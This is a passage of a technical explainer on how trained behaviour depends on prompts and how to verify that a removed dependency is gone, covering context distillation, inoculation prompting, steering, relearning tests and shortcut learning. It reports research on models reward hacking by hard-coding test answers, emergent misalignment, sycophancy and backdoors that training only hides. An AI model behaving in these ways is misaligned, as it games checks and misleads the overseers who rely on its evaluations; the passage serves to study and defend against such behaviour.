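Budathoki and colleagues also measured the students' "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Its similarity to the original, where 1 means no change, fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 after distillation with the template but stayed at 0.97 or above after distillation without it. They took every measurement with the template in place, so the results don't show what changed for plain text.

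The researchers suggest distilling without the template and deploying with it. Like Lyu and colleagues' strategy, this should help only where the developer controls the format of every request.

### Moving the prompt's effect into the weights

Context distillation is the most direct way to remove a dependency on a prompt. It trains the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. If c is the prompt and p₀ is the original model, with its weights frozen, the new weights minimise

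L(θ) = average over x of KL( p₀(y | c, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. A simpler version is to collect the model's answers with the prompt, delete the prompt from the records and fine-tune the model on what remains. Both versions use the prompt to train the model to behave the same way without it.

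If the model would give the same answer to a request with and without the prompt, the loss is already zero and the model learns nothing from that example. To make a model internalise a safety prompt, developers therefore need to train it on harmful and borderline requests where the prompt changes its answer. Training on these answers also can't improve the model's behaviour beyond what the prompt achieved.

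Both points apply to an experiment in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026). Riché and Warncke asked a model to answer about 10,000 requests while showing two traits at once, such as speaking French and being playful. They then used the answers for fine-tuning, with a different prompt or none. The model had answered in French only about three-quarters of the time, which limited what fine-tuning could teach.

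The model could also come to depend on the new prompt. When every training request began with the same unrelated fact, neither trait appeared in tests that omitted it. A fixed instruction had the same effect, but when the researchers used many rephrasings of the instruction, most of the French came back. Developers who distil a prompt into a model should therefore vary the surrounding text during training, or the model may come to depend on that text instead of the original prompt.

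Budathoki and colleagues also tried a setup resembling context distillation, in which the teacher saw the chat template and the student didn't. On HarmBench, the Llama student complied with 11.4% of harmful requests, compared with 12.2% before distillation, and the Gemma student with 12.5%, compared with 11.6%. This is mildly reassuring, since distillation did more harm when the teacher and student used the same format. But the training requests were all harmless and the tests used the template, so these results aren't evidence that the students had learned to refuse without it.

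### Using the dependency on purpose

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect. Suppose the only available training data teaches a useful skill together with an unwanted behaviour. The developer adds a prompt requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves the prompt out when the model is in use. If the model ties the behaviour to the prompt, it will rarely show the behaviour when the prompt is absent.

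Two teams published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model almost always answered new questions in English, but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the prompt, the model reliably answered in French.

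The team also used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: one of insecure code, one of reward hacking and one containing only eccentric opinions about art and music. The same short prompt, which described the assistant as malicious, greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three other models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

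*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller models in four settings, one of which involved a spurious feature. In that setting, a Llama model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation. During training, the researchers added an inoculation prompt saying that reviews about ambiance have higher scores. The best such prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. Unlike last-layer retraining, this method needs no balanced examples, but the developer has to know the cue and describe it.

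In the coding setting, every training solution was a hack that passed the visible test without solving the problem, and the inoculation prompts were requests for such hacks. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than before fine-tuning, presumably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the hacked solutions. All four prompts worked better than the strategy of Lyu and colleagues. In the other settings, inoculation made models less likely to agree with users' wrong answers to maths questions and less abusive in replies to Reddit posts.

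The results depended heavily on wording. In the maths setting, replacing "behave" with "respond" in an otherwise identical prompt made it far less effective.

### Why requesting a behaviour can prevent it

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. The loss function makes this plausible. Suppose a model chooses between a good and a bad answer, and the training data contains the bad one. As with the image classifiers, the example's weight in the gradient is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the bad answer. If p is 2% without the prompt and 90% with it, the prompt reduces this weight from 0.98 to 0.10. The method deliberately uses gradient starvation, with the prompt as the easy cue.

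If the explanation is right, prompts that elicit more of the behaviour before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the original model didn't follow instructions and none of the prompts elicited any hacking, so the prompts couldn't be compared. Tan and colleagues tested the idea by first teaching a model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals. "You are Bob" then protected about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" protected less well than an instruction to use capitals, and it is unclear why.

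One member of the second team changed their mind about the mechanism. The original theory was that a model that hacks on request is still obeying its instructions, so training doesn't teach it to disobey. In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the project, the team member instead suggests that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data does, so training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

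If an inoculation prompt elicits all the behaviour in the training data, wanted and unwanted, the loss is low from the start and the model learns very little. Riché and Warncke warn that this may explain some of the method's apparent successes. Inoculation also can't teach a skill that the data lacks. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, which requires giving the right answer as well as avoiding flattery.

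### The behaviour remains available

Both teams found that inoculation doesn't delete the behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring back emergent misalignment with a system prompt that merely mentioned the security of the code. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they checked more likely to misbehave when asked to.

Later work found it hard to predict which prompts will bring a trained behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a trait could return with prompts that were similar to the training prompt, meant the opposite or shared only a few words with it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar results for a method that applies inoculation at an earlier stage of training. The model's internal state may be a better guide than the prompt's wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation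 Prompting* (2026), the prompts that brought a behaviour back most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one it had been in during training. This similarity predicted the return better than any comparison of the texts did, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one family of models.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measured both sides of the effect in models with 27 to 32 billion weights. They used a version of the method from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) that mixes in clean examples without the inoculation prompt. The table shows how often the models cheated on new coding problems by hard-coding the answer to the visible test, in per cent:

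| Model | Prompt at test time | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Doesn't ask for cheating | Not reported | 96.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen | Asks for it | 31.5 | 96.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemma | Doesn't ask for cheating | Not reported | 98.5 | 5.3 |
| Gemma | Asks for it | 96.9 | 97.5 | 80.1 |
| OLMo | Doesn't ask for cheating | Not reported | 87.1 | 5.7 |
| OLMo | Asks for it | 40.1 | 93.6 | 80.9 |

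Inoculation was therefore very effective under ordinary prompts, and the inoculated models also cheated less on request than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones. But the Qwen and OLMo models were still about twice as likely to cheat on request as before fine-tuning.

Africa and Holmes propose replacing the English prompt with a new token that users can't type, and removing the token before deployment. They first train the token on pairs of answers with and without the trait, so that the model associates it with the trait. On a dataset of reckless sports advice, 32% of the Qwen model's answers were misaligned when the English prompt was typed after ordinary inoculation, compared with 0.1% after this method. Putting the token back restored the trait, so the method had suppressed the trait without removing it. The method failed for flattery and harassment. In two of the three models, an automated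 search with access to the weights could recover part of the trait.

They also compared it with the gradient routing method of Ward and colleagues, in which flagged examples update only a separate set of added parameters that the developer deletes before deployment. Routing usually left less of the unwanted trait but could also remove useful behaviour. The Gemma model trained on sports advice was meant to add historical background, and it did so in 13% of answers with routing and 89% with the hidden token.

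### How much would any fixed prompt do?

Riché and Warncke argue that part of the benefit doesn't depend on the prompt's content. If every training example contains the same sentence, the model may tie everything it learns to that sentence, so all of it weakens when the sentence is removed, an effect they call conditionalisation. A test without the training prompt would then make inoculation look more selective than it is.

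They repeated seven experiments from the two original papers and added training runs with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. In five of the seven, at least one irrelevant prompt moderately or strongly suppressed some trait. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both habits carry over slightly better, and the coding experiment was inconclusive. Using one neutral system prompt in training and a different one in testing also reduced emergent misalignment in some cases.

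Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted trait, as we would expect if the fixed wording had caused the suppression, but it often restored the unwanted trait too. With insecure code, rephrasing completely removed the protection against emergent misalignment. Rephrasing might also weaken genuine inoculation by making the prompt's meaning slower to learn, so the size of its effect isn't an exact measure of conditionalisation. Each data point came from a single training run, and the models were weaker than those in some of the original experiments.

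The original papers contain evidence that the prompt's meaning matters too. Wichers and colleagues tried four unrelated instructions in the coding setting, and all did much worse than requests for hacking. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and it gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found more protection from prompts that elicit the trait than from placebos. Some of that protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. Conditionalisation can't easily explain this, because the model should show everything it had tied to the prompt when the prompt is present.

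Without the prompt, Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code but lost the broader misalignment, which also seems to count against conditionalisation. However, a reply in the comments on Riché and Warncke's post suggests that conditionalisation may weaken indirect effects of training before it weakens what the data directly teaches. Emergent misalignment is an indirect effect, so it could disappear first even with an irrelevant prompt.

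Riché and Warncke think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well, and that the share due to conditionalisation varies between experiments. An inoculation experiment without an irrelevant-prompt control therefore probably shows the correct direction of the effect but may overstate its size.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both October papers studied only supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, *Conditional misalignment* cites a 2025 result from Anthropic, in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production training environment. Those tests didn't use the training prompt, so they don't rule out that the misalignment returns under a similar prompt. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for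 Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite Wong and others (2026), who found that the method only partly protected against reward hacking itself.

General prompts seem to work better in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, points out that a specific prompt assumes the developer knows how the model will cheat. The developer can learn this from the data in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts while the prompt is present, so any hack that training rewards was already reasonably likely under that prompt. This would explain why a general permission to exploit the scoring can be enough, though the explanation needs a direct test.

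### Preventative steering

A developer can also put the unwanted trait into the model's activations instead of its prompt. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and others that Wichers and colleagues cite as related work, calls this preventative steering. A persona vector v is the model's average activation on answers that show a trait minus its average on answers that don't. During fine-tuning, the training program adds this vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

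h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. The developer stops adding it after training. Suppose the data calls for a trait at strength 1, and the model's own weights supply an amount w that starts at 0. If steering supplies 0.8, training only has to raise w to 0.2, and 0.2 is all that remains after the steering stops. If steering supplies 1.5, training pushes w down to −0.5, so too much steering could make the model overcorrect. Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach, since it blocks the direction instead of supplying it.

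Unlike a prompt's effect, a vector's effect doesn't depend on wording or on whether the model complies. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation prompts often failed to elicit misalignment before training, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Another advantage is that users can't type a vector. But to use one, the developer needs examples of the trait and access to the model's activations, whereas a prompt requires only a description of the trait.

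Replacing the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model keeps the behaviour the developer wants. An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights that elicits the trait during training and is removed afterwards. When Africa and Holmes tested one on the sports data, typed prompts brought back less misalignment in two of three models, but the desired habit of adding historical background disappeared. A model's new behaviour could likewise come to depend on a steering vector, and all of it could weaken when the vector is removed. A random vector of the same length would be the natural control, like the irrelevant prompt in Riché and Warncke's experiments.

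### Testing with other prompts

A removal test for a prompt should compare the same model on the same requests under several conditions:

| Prompt at test time | What a change in behaviour would suggest |
|---|---|
| The usual system prompt | This is the baseline |
| No system prompt | The model relies on the usual prompt or on having one |
| Several unrelated prompts | The model relies on the usual prompt's wording or meaning |
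| Prompts that resemble one used in training, including ones with the opposite meaning | Training tied a behaviour to that prompt |

The test should measure useful skills as well as safety, because conditionalisation can weaken both. If harmful answers rise from 1% with the usual prompt to 10% with none, the prompt is a safety scaffold and the immediate gap is 9 points. Suppose instead that they stay at 1% with no prompt and with nine of ten unrelated prompts, but reach 15% with the tenth. The average across the ten is only 2.4%, so developers should also report the result for the worst prompt, for the same reason that they report worst-group accuracy.

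A no-prompt test can easily include a prompt by accident, because some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the developer supplies none, so the developer should inspect the exact text that reaches the model. Riché and Warncke add that behaviour can become tied to the template's markers, even if the system prompts varied during training. A model that will ever receive plain text, without the template, needs a separate test on it. Budathoki and colleagues found most of the damage in their student models with such a test.

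Developers comparing training methods should also train a control model with an irrelevant prompt. Suppose misaligned answers fall from 20% to 2% with an inoculation prompt and to 8% with an irrelevant one. The presence of a fixed prompt could then explain up to 12 points of the 18-point drop, so the comparison supports attributing only the remaining 6 to the prompt's meaning. The test prompt should differ from the prompts used to train each model, including the baseline, so that all the models face a similar change.

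If a model passes with no prompt and with unrelated prompts, it probably doesn't need its usual prompt to behave well. An unwanted behaviour could still return after a cue that nobody tried or a little more training, so a relearning test is also needed. If the model fails, the developer can either make sure the prompt is always present, or use context distillation with varied prompts and then test the new model under all four conditions.

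## Checking that the dependency is gone and not merely hidden

A model can stop showing a behaviour while keeping almost all of the mechanism that produced it. Researchers call this suppression, and reserve "removal" for cases where the mechanism is gone too. An unusual input or a little more training may bring a suppressed behaviour back. Earlier examples include the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training only made harder to notice, and the traits that some prompts could still elicit after inoculation.

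Whether suppression is good enough depends on what will happen to the model next. The repaired Waterbirds network can still detect water, but its new last layer relies less on that information. This is fine if the classifier won't be trained further, but riskier if someone later fine-tunes the network on photographs in which water predicts the label again.

### How fine-tuning can hide an ability

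In an early demonstration, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers to count how often a letter appears in a string, nearly always the letter a. It then fine-tuned them to count b, on strings that always had exactly one more b than a. A network could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding 1, and the networks with little earlier practice on b did badly on strings where this relationship didn't hold.

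After this fine-tuning, the networks no longer gave the number of a's, but they could still compute it. When the learning rate had been small, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the networks give the number of a's again and made them worse at counting b's. Jain and colleagues call a small, localised change of this kind, made by fine-tuning, a "wrapper".

Later studies found similar effects in much larger language models. Most of these studies concern machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had apparently forgotten facts about authors. When the researchers supplied the usual wording of the answer up to the author's name, the models filled in the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the wording that normally came before the name.

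### Repeating the removal test

The removal test should come first because it measures the dependency directly. Developers should run it with the component missing and with the component misleading, since the Waterbirds network seemed almost free of its dependency when tested on plain grey backgrounds. They should also vary how the component appears, because a mushroom classifier that ignores wooden rulers may still react to a steel one. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) makes the same distinction for unlearned content. A low score on standard queries is the minimum evidence of removal, and the evidence is stronger if the score stays low on altered queries and after deliberate attempts to recover the content.

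A score can also change too much. The goal is for the ruler to make no difference to the mushroom classifier's answers. If the repaired classifier now calls mushrooms edible more often when a ruler lies beside them, it still depends on the ruler, but in the opposite direction.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found this kind of overshoot in language models by comparing unlearned models with one that other developers had retrained without the forget set. Methods that push down the probability of the unwanted text produced models with a KL divergence of 0.7 to 1.2 from the retrained model, compared with about 0.1 for methods designed to restore the model's earlier behaviour. A model that does much worse on the forgotten material than one never trained on it has probably learned to avoid the material.

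### Probing for the feature

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from the network's internal activations. To look for a hidden ruler detector, a developer would record the activations for photographs with and without rulers, train a probe on some of the activations, and test it on the rest.

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because a probe can often find a feature in a network that has never used it. Jain and colleagues used two baselines when they tried to stop small language models from writing stories with a twist. They probed models trained on twists to find the accuracy to expect if nothing had changed, and models that had never seen twists to find the accuracy to expect after complete removal. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, none of their three methods removed a meaningful amount of the information about twists.

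A failed probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, because the weights may contain knowledge that the recorded activations don't reveal. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point to RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted topic. Probes do badly on these models, yet carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge.

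### How a relearning test works

A relearning test measures how little further training brings a removed behaviour back. It is purely a way to evaluate the repair, so developers run it on copies and delete them afterwards:

1. Copy the repaired model, and find or train a control model that performs equally well but never had the dependency.
2. Train both on a small dataset in which the old dependency is useful again, such as photographs with rulers beside the poisonous mushrooms.
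3. Repeat the removal test every few steps.
4. Compare how much training each model needs before the dependency reaches a chosen level.

A quick return suggests suppression because a few small updates can undo a wrapper but usually can't build a complicated mechanism from nothing. Jain and colleagues' story models show why the test needs several measurements. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, in per cent, for the fine-tuning method that initially looked most successful:

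| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then fine-tuned to avoid them | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The two models look identical before retraining and similar after 3,000 steps, so a test at either point would have missed the difference. The percentages are all close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests very small samples. However, all six fine-tuned models in the study were ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps, although some also started ahead.

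Relearning can also reverse the ranking of removal methods. When Cloud and colleagues labelled every forest story in their small language model's training data, RMU initially damaged the model's predictions of forest stories more than any other method did. Most of that damage disappeared after they retrained each model on 64 forest stories, and the model that had never trained on forest stories before then was the most resistant to relearning.

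*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, quickly regained accuracy after unlearning. One common unlearning method lowered its accuracy on the forget set (the data to be unlearned) from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single pass of training on that set brought accuracy back to about 77%. Training on other data also raised accuracy, but more slowly.

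That recovery is ambiguous by itself because the retraining data contained the forgotten material, so the model could have learned it again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by dividing the forgotten facts, such as the dates of unrelated events, into two groups that give no clues about each other. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. If accuracy on the second group rises, the model must still have contained those facts.

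They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Each time, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They then compared its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left other abilities largely intact. Facts the researchers had added in a separate fine-tuning stage seemed harder to recover. A removal method that works on a dependency planted for a test may therefore work less well on one from pretraining.

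Developers could adapt this design to spurious features. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier once relied on the metal tokens of five hospitals. Developers could retrain a copy on X-rays in which four hospitals' tokens predict the diagnosis, then test whether it also relies on the fifth hospital's token. They would need a control, because learning to use four tokens might make any network more sensitive to a fifth.

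### Quick learning without any hidden dependency

The main objection to relearning tests, which Deeb and Roger raise themselves, is that a capable model learns many things quickly, whether or not it knew them before. The number of retraining steps therefore means little without a reliable baseline.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained language models on records of chess games. For some of the models, they kept the moves that answer a check in the text but excluded them from the training loss. When they later included those moves in the loss, these models needed at most 0.78% as much data to learn the skill as a network starting from random weights. (The figure rises to between 3.1% and 7.5% if it includes a warm-up period on other moves.) Someone who saw only this rapid learning could easily have concluded that the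 skill had been hidden, even though the models had never been trained to answer a check.

Models that had learned the skill and then lost it relearned it faster than clean controls that had never had it, even when both started from the same score. The controls needed 5 to 20 times as much data for chess, 4 to 11 times as much for a rule about the text notation of molecules, and only 0.8 to 2.7 times as much for a grammar rule in ordinary web text. The test therefore barely distinguished the two groups on the grammar rule, possibly because the removal methods hadn't lowered that skill to the controls' level.

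Marosi and Antal also trained the chess models on an artificial rule with scrambled answers that was just as hard for a new network to learn. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn this rule as the real one. General learning speed alone therefore can't explain how quickly they learned the real rule. Their other chess training had already taught them much of it.

The clearest sign of suppression came from further training that still left out the test answers. Models trained to unlearn the skill by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted examples, recovered most of it within 12 steps. Their scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.91, while those of never-trained models changed by less than 0.03. A developer can run the same test by training the repaired model on ordinary data in which the old cue is absent or uninformative. If the dependency returns, the model probably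 still had it.

### Choosing the control

A poor control can make a suppressed dependency look removed, or a removed one look suppressed. Models need less data to learn a missing skill as their general ability improves. In one of Marosi and Antal's runs with a 7-billion-weight model, one checkpoint learned the capitals of countries with 15% of the data that a new network needed, and a later checkpoint needed only 1.8%. If the control has trained less than the repaired model, the repaired model may relearn the dependency faster just because of its extra training.

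The control's training data also has to be free of the old cue. Otherwise the control will learn quickly too, and the repaired model will look better than it is. Small chess models that had trained on just 3% of the answers to check needed only a quarter as much later training as models that had trained on none.

An unfamiliar cue provides a second comparison. Suppose the repaired mushroom classifier starts relying on rulers again after 40 steps, while the control takes 200. If both need about 200 steps to start relying on a coin, the repaired model has probably kept something specific to rulers. If the repaired model also starts relying on the coin after 40 steps, it picks up cues faster in general.

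Unusually slow relearning doesn't prove that a dependency is gone. The removal method may have damaged the model's ability to learn, and some methods are designed to make fine-tuning harder. Xu and colleagues found that heavy, repeated unlearning could permanently harm the abilities they wanted to keep as well as the ones they wanted to remove. They found one case of lasting forgetting without this damage, which they describe only as "seemingly irreversible". In *UNO* (2025), which tests unlearning in image generators, models that had undergone unlearning relearned handwritten digits more slowly than a retrained control did, but relearned celebrity faces faster. Those results come from a single run with 20 examples, but they suggest that a method needs to be tested separately on each dataset.

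Relearning tests are probably less sensitive for simple shortcuts than for knowledge. An ordinary network relies heavily on Waterbirds backgrounds after one epoch, so even a clean control will learn to use them quickly. Developers should measure often during the first few steps, and give more weight to the removal test if they still can't tell the two models apart.

### When another shortcut takes over

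A model can lose one dependency by relying more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. Each image shows a car, which the network must classify as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The two spurious features are the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each matches the type of car in 95% of training images, so both are misleading in only 0.25%.

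They measured how far accuracy falls below the overall average when one or both cues are misleading. The table gives these gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
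| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining, labels for both cues | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Group DRO with only background labels greatly reduced reliance on the background but more than doubled the gap for the object. A developer who checked only the worst group, where both cues are misleading, could have missed this because accuracy there rose from 29.3% to 39.5%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the gap for each cue separately.

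The exchange happens because the object still matches the car in about 95% of the examples in each combination of car and background, so the network can lower every group's loss by relying on the object.

Methods that try to infer the groups can have the same problem. A network trained for one epoch relied mainly on the background, and when Just Train Twice used its mistakes, the object gap increased from 11.2 to 13.3 points. A network trained for two epochs had come to rely more on the object, and using its mistakes instead increased the background gap from 15.3 to 23.3 points.

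Li and colleagues found the effect in real photographs too. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every test image, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures made classifiers less dependent on texture, but a watermark then increased accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30.

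The proposed remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each type of altered image and learns which one to use for a new image. On UrbanCars, it reduced the gaps to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. It doesn't need labels for the cues, but the developer has to know what the cues are and how to alter them.

Later work has not settled how shortcuts interact. *MiMu* (2025) trained models on photographs with background and watermark cues, and found that performance with several shortcuts often fell between the results for each one alone. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, lists measuring these interactions as an open problem, especially when a shortcut is unknown. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) studies the narrower question of how one cue's influence changes as a trained image classifier processes a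 picture.

After a repair, developers should repeat the whole search for cues, including those that previously looked harmless. They should compare each gap with its value before the repair, because a small dependency may have grown.

### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose a repaired model passes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For n trials, it is

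upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

If 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 trials will produce no failures.

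The formula assumes that trials are independent. Thirty requests, each phrased in ten ways, make 300 trials, but if the model treats every version of a request alike, only 30 of them are independent and the bound is 9.5%. The trials must also be new, because once developers have repaired a model until it passes a particular set of tests, passing that set is no longer good evidence of how it behaves on other inputs.

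Random trials are an inefficient way to find behaviour that depends on a rare condition. Suppose a model fails half the time when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 requests. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, so 300 random requests would produce no failures 86% of the time. Ten requests that contain the phrase would almost certainly produce at least one. But targeted trials can bound the failure rate only for the condition they target, and developers have to think of that condition first.

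When some errors are normal, the useful measure is the difference in accuracy between the repaired model and the control. Suppose the repaired mushroom classifier gets 91% of 1,000 photographs with misleading rulers right, and the control gets 93% of another 1,000 right. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 4.4. That isn't statistically significant, but a true gap of 4 points is still plausible.

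### What a claim of removal should state

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that claims should go no further than the results demonstrated, and should state costs and limits separately for each setting. For the mushroom classifier, a claim of removal could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | Rulers beside the mushroom |
| Conditions tested | Rulers absent, matching and misleading; wooden and steel rulers; no test with other measuring tools |
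| Control model | Same design and amount of training, on photographs without rulers |
| Retraining budget | 1,000 steps to remove the dependency; up to 500 steps in the relearning test |
| Remaining gap | 2 points with misleading rulers (95% interval −0.4 to 4.4) |
| Relearning | Reliance on rulers returned after 180 steps, compared with 200 for the control |
| Other changes | Accuracy on ordinary photographs down 1 point; no larger gap for the other cues tested |

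Anyone who claims that a dependency is gone should say if there was no clean control, because the relearning result is much harder to interpret without one. They should also identify the exact version of the model they tested. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to make it cheaper to run, can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Developers who compress or fine-tune a model after removing a dependency should therefore repeat the tests on the version that people will use.
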